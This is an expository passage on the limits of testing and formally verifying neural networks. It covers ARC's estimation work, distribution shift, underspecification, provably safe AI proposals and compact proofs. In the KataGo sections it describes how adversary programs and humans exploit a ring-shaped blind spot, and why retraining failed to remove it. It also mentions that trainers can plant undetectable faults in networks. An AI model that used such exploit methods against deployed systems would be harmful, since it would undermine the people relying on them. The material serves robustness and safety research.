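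In Phase 2 the order reversed, and cumulant methods beat sampling. 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth in September, puts the advantage at around 200 times in *Everything we tried*. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, so lower is better. 504aldo scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, against roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for sampling. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so much of the work went into reducing its computation. Third-order cumulants take about 95% of the computation that remains. Leaving out the contributions of the older layers would save much of that, but it made the error at least six times larger.

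A contestant reported these figures for a public leaderboard, and a language model wrote the code. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, and the organisers will decide the prizes by running the programs on new networks. But the reversal fits the conjectured formula. Going from 32 layers of 256 units to 16 layers of 1,024 reduces L/n by a factor of 8 and, for K = 3, the error bound by a factor of 512.

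### Why random networks are the easier case

Cumulant propagation works because the low-order statistics contain nearly everything that matters in a wide random network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, so a method would need a way to tell which ones to track. ARC suspects that some form of advice, updated at every training step, could identify them, but it has not yet shown how to do this.

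Units 2 and 4 of the 432-parameter network illustrate the difficulty, because they follow rules that averages and covariances do not express. Their sum never decreases, whatever the network reads, and unit 4 is positive only when the newest number is the largest so far. The network is also narrow, with only 16 units. In a wide random network of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, which is 1/32 for 1,024 units but 1/4 for 16.

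A random feedforward network has new weights at every layer, so a chance pattern in one layer is unlikely to fit the next. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a chance pattern can reinforce itself. ARC therefore expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to understand than random feedforward ones, and connects this with recurrent networks' ability to simulate any computer. It thinks a method for random recurrent networks might be a large part of a method for all networks.

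## Go programs and retrained recurrent networks: faults that appear when inputs change

ARC measured its networks' accuracy on lists of normally distributed random numbers. Their accuracy could be quite different on other lists, and any test result may not hold for inputs unlike those tested.

If a system fails on a share p of its inputs and a tester draws N inputs independently at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN) when p is small. This drops to 5% when pN is about 3. So after N tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. That limit is 0.3% after a thousand tests and 3 in a billion after a billion tests.

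The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. To see why, divide the possible inputs into regions. The overall failure rate is

Σ (share of inputs in the region) × (failure rate in the region).

A distribution shift changes the share of inputs that fall in each region, even if the failure rate inside each region stays the same. Suppose a system always fails in one region and nowhere else, and one test input in a billion lies in that region. A million tests would almost certainly miss it, and a billion would have a 37% chance of missing it. The table shows what happens in use if the system processes 10,000 inputs a day.

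| Share of inputs in the region | Failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | One every 274 years |
| 1 in 1 million | One every 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | Ten a day |

Intel and IBM disagreed about how often the Pentium's division fault would cause errors, partly because they assumed different frequencies for the divisors that trigger it. By then everyone knew about the fault, but until a fault is discovered, testers have no reason to separately test the inputs that trigger it.

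### Many networks with the same score

Training can reach the same test score in many ways, and the resulting networks may behave differently on other inputs. In a simple memory task, for example, a network reads −1, 0 or 1 at each step and has to return the last number that wasn't 0. One network holds the stored number steady, while in another it fades by 2% per step. If anything below 0.5 counts as a failure, the second network fails after 35 zeros in a row, when a stored 1 has dropped to 0.49.

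If 30% of the inputs are non-zero, the chance that the last 35 were all zeros is 0.7³⁵, or about 4 in a million, so most tests would find no difference between the two networks. If only 1% of the inputs are non-zero, the chance is 0.99³⁵, or about 70%, and the second network fails that often.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied such differences in 3,400 trained networks. They used four tasks:

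| Task | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Return the last non-zero input on each of several channels |
| Delayed discrimination | Compare two pulses separated by a delay and report which was larger |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave of a given frequency |
| Path integration | Keep track of a position from speeds and directions |

For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, usually with 128 units. They stopped training each network when its error fell below a threshold set for that task, so the networks had nearly the same score. They then compared the networks in three ways.

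- Behaviour. They doubled the length of the sequences, or the delay in the discrimination task, and measured how widely the networks' errors varied.
- Dynamics. They recorded how each network's hidden state changed over time and fitted a linear rule that predicts the next step from the current one. The distance between two networks is the difference between their rules, after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.
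- Weights. They compared the feedback weights directly, after renumbering the units of one network to match the other, since the order of the units has no effect on the output.

Four changes to the task or the training affected how much the networks differed.

| Change | Behaviour on longer sequences | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
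| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. Feature learning is the extent to which training changes what the units respond to, rather than using their initial responses. The penalties favoured weight matrices that had many zeros or combined only a few simple patterns.

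The result for feature learning is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to judge a network by its internal workings. With stronger feature learning, networks worked more alike on the training task but behaved less alike on longer sequences. In a later summary under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that strong feature learning makes networks fit the training task too closely. The result for size holds when the strength of feature learning is kept constant, but enlarging a recurrent network in the ordinary way tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike.

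These measurements show how much the networks differ from each other, not whether they are right. Fifty networks that all made the same mistake on longer sequences would count as perfectly consistent.

Other studies confirm that one task can have several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions in networks trained with identical settings. A network's activity on familiar inputs partly predicted which kind of solution it had, so inspecting that activity can reveal some differences that a test score doesn't show. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for a single rhythm-switching task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to produce unusual solutions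 by penalising each new network if its activity is too easy to predict from that of earlier ones. Some of these networks did better than the usual ones under difficult new conditions, so ordinary training doesn't always find the solution that works best when conditions change.

An invariant found in one network may therefore not hold in another with the same wiring, training data and score.

### Underspecification

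D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had described the general problem earlier, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 is true of 3 and 7 and also of 5 and 5.

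A held-out test estimates a model's average performance on future data from the same source. It cannot distinguish between models that differ only on other data, so which of them training produces may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues varied such choices in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The resulting models scored about equally on held-out data but differed on "stress tests", which use specially chosen inputs. Some stress tests measure performance separately for different groups of people or kinds of input. Others use data from a changed source, or make one specific change to an input and check how the output responds.

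They distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure. They cite a network that diagnosed skin cancer by relying heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so any network that made the best use of that data would rely on them, and retraining would not help. In an underspecified system, by contrast, some of the equally good models may be free of the fault, but the held-out test can't identify them.

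D'Amour and colleagues sensibly recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that users need, but this only helps with conditions that somebody has thought of.

### A shape that KataGo misjudges

The best-documented latent fault in a very capable network is found in programs that play the board game Go, and several separately developed programs share it. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network that rates positions with a search that looks ahead. It learned by playing against itself. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than any human.

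Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo misjudges large groups whose stones form a closed ring. The opponent can surround and capture such a group, but KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

To measure the fault, they trained an adversary, a program whose only aim was to beat KataGo. It plays Go badly in general and loses to human amateurs. These were its results against KataGo:

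| Visits per move | Games | Lost by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

People can exploit the fault without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

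In normal play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by concentrating on territory instead of fighting. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes him as saying before the match that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible". The match involved a later version of KataGo than the expert's games, but the contrast gives an idea of how badly a program can play in some kinds of position while playing better than any human in others.

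Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the fault before them. Large rings that are open to capture are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo's developer guessed that they occur in fewer than one in a thousand. Self-play would not make them much more common, because both sides misjudge these positions in the same way and neither has a reason to aim for them.

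The developer also suggested a cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. It could estimate how safe a group is by passing a count of adjacent empty points from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and include the same points twice. Wang and colleagues found some evidence about where the error arises by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the ring in one of them. The network's internal values were similar up to layer 25, but a few differed strongly at layer 26.

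Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution causes the fault. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still had the fault. They now suspect that self-play causes it, though they do not rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would avoid it.

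### Retraining removes the example but not the fault

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the training games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 test games to a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move.

By the 3/N rule, 50 games without a loss put the loss rate below 6%. But that limit applies only to games against the adversary as it was then. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo, even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

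Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a new variant of the fault in each round. The other was the vision transformer. They trained a new adversary against each finished program.

| Defence | Visits per move | Lost to a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
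| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds nearly every time. It then lost to an adversary that built a ring around a very small group. The rings in different rounds varied in size, position and the stones they enclosed. To a human these differences are slight, and all the variants are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently learned the individual variants but not the general rule, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs pick up easily.

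The December 2023 version of KataGo also has an unrelated fault. In certain positions it gives away two stones for no reason, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. An adversary that aimed for this won 91% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits.

The defences did increase the compute needed to train new adversaries. One adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make exploiting the fault require an impractical amount of compute. Tseng and colleagues also think a large enough collection of examples might work, if someone finds a more efficient way to generate them.

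Changing the network's design has also reduced the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. This cut an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%, and the new network also played better overall. But experience with KataGo suggests that an adversary trained specifically against the new design would win more often.

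### What it takes to remove a hidden fault

Someone first has to find the region of inputs where the network fails. Training the original adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo itself. In the nine rounds of alternating training, finding new variants of the attack took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Go suits such a search because every game ends with a clear winner, whereas a search for faults in a speech recogniser would need someone to supply the right answers. Some faults may be impossible to find in practice, since theorists have shown, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a person who trains a network can plant certain faults that no efficient method can detect.

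A verifier also needs a statement of what the network should do in the region. In principle, the rules of Go provide one, which is that the program should never make a move that turns a winning position into a losing one. But nobody can calculate which positions on a full-sized board are winning. Tseng and colleagues note that it isn't obvious what robustness means for a Go program, and they use three partial definitions. The program should not make game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid, training an adversary against it should take a lot of computation, and extra search should help it overcome its weaknesses. None of these defines which outputs are acceptable for a given set of inputs, which a verifier needs, though they are reasonable aims for an experiment.

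Even with a specification, the region to verify would be enormous. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A billion tests per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 10¹⁴⁵ of them. A proof would have to bound the network's rating over all boards that contain a vulnerable ring, though it could do so without listing them. Two such boards can differ in dozens of stones, so a local robustness certificate for one would not cover the other. The proof would also have to account for the search, because KataGo's choice of move depends on many network evaluations.

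Repair is easiest when the fault is confined to one part of the design. Intel repaired the Pentium by changing entries in one table. The loop that reads the table and the loop's invariant stayed the same, so an engineer could have verified the repair by checking each new entry.

One of KataGo's faults had a fix almost as simple. When it played without search, KataGo could be induced to pass too early, ending the game while it was behind on points. An adversary using this trick won 99.9% of its games. Wang and colleagues added a handwritten rule that forbids passing until it can no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo's playing strength hardly changed. The rule works because passing is a single move and one can tell from the rules of Go exactly when it is safe, but no one has written a comparable rule for rings of stones.

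Changing a few weights by hand rarely fixes a network. Bollig's three-unit network is wrong by more than 0.1 on 3.8% of its inputs because a weight of −0.1 makes one unit switch off too early. Changing that weight to 0 keeps the unit on, but the other weights partly compensated for the −0.1, so the changed network is wrong by more than 0.1 on 94% of its inputs.

Developers therefore retrain, which usually changes all the weights a little. A proof about the old weights no longer applies, even for inputs that had nothing to do with the fault. The ACAS Xu developers planned to retrain a network to correct one wrong instruction. They would then have had to prove its other properties again, which would have taken hours or days each with the tools of the time. If the weights hardly change, a verifier may be able to reuse some of its earlier case splits. But the repair has to change the output substantially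 for some inputs, and dense wiring makes it hard to confine that change to those inputs.

Faults can also appear or disappear as training continues. An adversary trained to beat the strongest version of KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but badly against an even earlier one. An adversary trained against that earliest version did badly against both later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have different weaknesses, so passing an old test after retraining is weak evidence that no new fault has appeared.

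A new version of a network is easier to distribute than a new version of a chip. Intel had to replace physical processors, while a developer can send out new weights as a download. Most of the expense of updating a network is therefore in finding out whether the new version is better.

### Would a proof survive the shift?

Defenders of formal verification can reply that all this is an argument for proof, since a proof over all inputs holds however often each one occurs. For a small recurrent network with a clear task, this is easy to demonstrate. Take the memory task from before, and a network with one unit:

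new h = tanh(2h + 6x).

The claim is that after reading a 1, and until the next −1, h stays above 0.9.

1. When the network reads a 1, h is at least −1, because tanh never goes lower. The new h is therefore at least tanh(4), which is more than 0.99.
2. When it reads a 0 and h is above 0.9, the new h is above tanh(1.8), or about 0.947.

The same argument with the signs reversed covers −1. The proof holds for a sequence of any length, whether 30% or 1% of the inputs are non-zero. The network whose memory faded by 2% per step would fail the same check, even if no one had guessed that long runs of zeros might become common.

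But the proof assumes that every input is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the network has stored a −1, so that h is about −0.96, and an ageing sensor sends 0.4. The new h is about 0.45, and after a few zeros it settles at 0.96, so the network now returns 1. If the sensor sends 0.2 instead, the network keeps the −1. Whether 0.4 should count as a signal or as noise depends on what the sensor measures. The original specification doesn't cover the case, so there is nothing to prove until someone decides how the network should treat such inputs. If an engineer decides that anything below 0.5 is noise, they can easily check the network against that rule and find that it fails.

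A specification can avoid this problem by covering every input the device can physically receive, as an adder's does. For a camera, those inputs include images of fog, of scenes through a damaged lens, and of objects that did not exist when the developers collected their data. If the specification leaves some of them out because nobody can state the right answer, a shift can still give the network inputs the proof doesn't cover.

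## Proposals to build AI systems that can be proved safe

Nobody designed the networks in the earlier cases with a proof in mind. Some researchers want to build only systems that come with a proof of safety. No algorithm can answer every question about every program, but an operator who runs only verified programs needs proofs only for those and can reject the rest.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that, for the most powerful AI, computers run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. The hardware would check the proof before running the code. AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, while people kept control of the specification and the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs would not be neural networks, because they consider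 the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify. They think networks succeed because they learn well, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

They call this the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. But this argument doesn't limit how long the proof can be. Any true property of a finite system can be proved by checking every case, but a network that takes photographs as input has too many cases for anyone to write that proof down. A system can therefore be safe without a proof that anyone could use.

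Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. Their systems have three parts besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
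- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or limits the probability that it doesn't

Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu already had this form. Its world model was the equations of motion and the assumption that the intruder flies straight, its specification was the 500-foot limit, and its verifier was the backward search. The earlier proofs about single instructions had no world model, so they could not rule out collisions.

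Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. The verifier may check only the AI's outputs, in which case the AI can remain a network that nobody understands.

Some proponents of provably safe AI suggest that an understandable world model may be easier to build than an understandable AI, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This is true, but simple rules do not make verification easy. The rules of Go are also short, and nobody can calculate from them which positions on a full-sized board are winning.

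### Objections about the network and about the world

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that these papers promise too much. He maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs and supports formal verification as one method among several. He first objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle, and that a proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers doesn't apply to the program that runs.

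The evidence supports his point about size. The largest network in the 2025 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the properties to be checked were narrow. Rounding is a smaller obstacle because some verifiers account for it. But neither proposal depends on verifying the weights of a large network. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace the network with code, and Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a check on its outputs.

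Hatfield-Dodds's objection about the world is harder to answer. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to refuse any order without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complicated.

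A narrower property would be much easier to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof only involves comparing strings of letters and needs no biology. But the proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. As with the robustness certificates for images, the property that can be stated exactly covers only part of what users need.

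Software has the same problem. An engineer can specify that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, because the program's own code determines whether that is true. It is much harder to specify that a program never harms another system. The program might send a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and trigger an unknown bug. Ruling this out would require a world model that includes every program this one might ever contact.

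In existing practice, formal verification is used for the easier task of proving properties of software, rather than outcomes in the physical world. Engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to show that bugs would not make the software fail, but they did not try to prove that the rover would land safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

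1. The model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow a person to do anything within a wide range instead of predicting one action.
2. Every argument that an AI is safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.
3. An AI that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so such pictures must be possible.

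The second reply is fair, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong. The third is weaker because a dangerous AI only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to work, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan.

The first reply has a price, which a formula in the same paper makes clear. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

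(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees its conclusion with a probability of only 37%. To guarantee 95%, ε would have to be about one in 20,000. Researchers usually estimate ε by comparing the model with observations. That estimate is a test result, so it can become wrong after a distribution shift, just as a network's measured accuracy can. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the world model during use and keeping a simpler, trusted backup that can take over.

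A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the physical machine follows the design, because the machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but they list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

The objections about the world are good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove a DNA synthesiser or a household robot harmless. But they apply equally to a hand-written controller, so they are not evidence that dense wiring or feedback makes verification impractical. That depends on whether a different way of building or analysing networks can make the proofs shorter.

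### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network helps to prove something about its behavior on all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

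The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. If a list contains 12 and 10, for example, 12 gets about 12 times as much weight as 10, so it mostly determines the answer.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which uses a network's weights to calculate a lower bound on its true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

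| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with two matrices simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, so running the network on all of them is feasible here but would not be for longer lists. The second strategy relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that two different small numbers can cause an error together only if one of them could cause it alone. Checking lists such as 7, 7, 20, 12 and 3, 3, 20, 12 is therefore enough to show that the network is right about 7, 3, 20, 12. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

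The shorter proofs consider parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each, which can greatly underestimate their total. Suppose one part contributes 10 when y is 0 and nothing when y is 1, and another does the opposite. The total is always 10, but the two worst cases add up to 0. Moving everything that depends only on y into one of the parts first gives the correct total. Without this step, the third strategy in the table would have proved an accuracy of only 34.9%.

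Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and usually gave weaker guarantees. When they applied the same proof strategy to different networks, they could prove higher accuracy for those that more closely followed the simple pattern in the explanation.

The main obstacle was that small errors with no known structure accumulated. The attention weights depend on a product of four matrices. One pattern in this product, which favours larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. But multiplying out the matrices takes many operations. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately and put a limit on the four remainders, which requires assuming that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so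 the proof established nothing useful.

The reason is the same one that makes interval bounds too wide in dense layers. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case to 10. A long calculation can show that the actual errors cancel by adding them up, but a short proof has to give a reason why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short reason exists. They suggest accepting estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees, as ARC has since done with its mechanistic estimates.

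These proofs are also limited because they establish only an average accuracy over all inputs, assuming that every list is equally likely. If the distribution shifted, someone would have to repeat the calculation with the new frequencies.

### Guarantees for explanations

Researchers have also used verifiers to check explanations of a network's behaviour. In many interpretability studies, researchers look for a small part of a network responsible for some behaviour, which they call a circuit, though it is not made of logic gates. They usually test it by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the outputs on sample inputs.

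Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the samples with proof. Their program removes one component at a time and gives the same image to the full network and the reduced one. It then uses α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, to try to prove that the outputs stay close for every small change to the image. If the proof succeeds, the program leaves the component out.

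The table compares the components found by sampling with those found by proof. Each component is a single unit for the digit images and a convolutional filter for the other images.

| Images | Components, by sampling | Share that held under all small changes | Components, by proof | Time for the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
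| German traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average, but most of the explanations it produced failed for at least one image very close to the samples. The proved explanations were only slightly larger.

Removing components one at a time may still leave more than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give the example of three components that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ and are joined by XOR, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the result is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the result, so a program that tries only single removals keeps both, although it could remove the pair. They proved that single removals never miss such a group if adding components never breaks agreement with the full network, and they found conditions that guarantee this property.

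*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the explanation stays the same despite a limited number of changes to the set of examples used to find it. This protects against explanations that depend on a few odd examples, but it doesn't limit what the network does on new inputs.

Neither method extends verification to larger networks. If a reduced network provably stays close to the full one, a proof about the reduced network can carry over to the full one. But to prove that they stay close, the verifier has to analyse both networks, which is at least as much work as verifying the full network directly.

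### Training networks with few connections

If dense connections cause much of the difficulty, developers could train networks with fewer of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to 0. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remained.

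They then gave each network 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense networks that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the small part, the network did badly at the task, so the part was necessary as well as sufficient.

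The part that handles quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. One unit becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The sign of that value determines the closing mark.

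Another part determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail for long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. When they tested longer lists, the network made the mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability.

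The researchers predicted this latent fault from the mechanism, before any test found it. But nobody knew what to look for in the case of KataGo's rings until a program had played against KataGo for a long time.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Removing more weights from a network of a given size makes its parts easier to understand but its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers have not managed to keep networks understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They interpreted only three parts by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They have also begun training sparse networks to imitate existing dense ones, and have preliminary results.

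*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense networks.

None of these studies proves anything about the networks. Gao and colleagues tested their explanations by experiment, on inputs from their own tasks. But sparse wiring made binarised image classifiers much faster to verify, and an explanation with nine connections is the kind of structure that Gross and colleagues needed for a short proof. A natural next step would be to prove a property of one of these small parts for text of any length. A complete proof would also have to show that the rest of the network never interferes with that part.

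### Checking the output instead of the network

The remaining option is to leave the network unverified and prove things only about its output. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof and is only 300 lines long, short enough for a person to inspect. If the checker is correct, any proof it accepts is valid, even one written by an untrusted network.

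Suppose a network writes a program that sorts lists. The specification might require that the numbers in the output never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker would correctly accept its proof. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With both conditions, an accepted proof guarantees correct sorting for every list, however the network came up with the program. The guarantee still depends on the compiler and the processor working correctly, and it covers running time only if the specification includes a time limit.

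Some useful tasks come with a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models translate old programs into safer programming languages. The old program defines what the new one should do, just as a ripple-carry adder can serve as the specification for a faster adder. The new program should also be free of certain kinds of security flaw, which engineers can define separately.

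The same approach can apply to actions. A network proposes an action, and a small verified program allows it only if it meets a fixed rule. The handwritten rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was a check of this kind. The rule for a home robot would need a world model, which has all the difficulties described above.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept this as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He expects that explicit code will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using networks for them. He also points out that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. A proof about a program the network wrote doesn't cover what the network does when someone uses it this way.

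Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid the first problem by extracting the algorithm from a trained network and rewriting it as code. So far the evidence is against this for all but the simplest networks, since ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as a human, and might come too late to help. They also propose using one AI to analyse another.

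### What AI theorem provers change

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, AI systems could already prove many theorems in formal languages, and they expected the rapid progress that followed. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language whose checker confirms every step. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, but they wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to check them. A formal checker is therefore still useful even when the prover is very good.

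Better provers should make some of the work in the earlier cases much easier. Intel's engineers, for example, had to write the invariant for the Core i7's control logic by hand. An AI that could suggest such invariants would save a lot of work, and a wrong suggestion would do no harm because the proof would fail.

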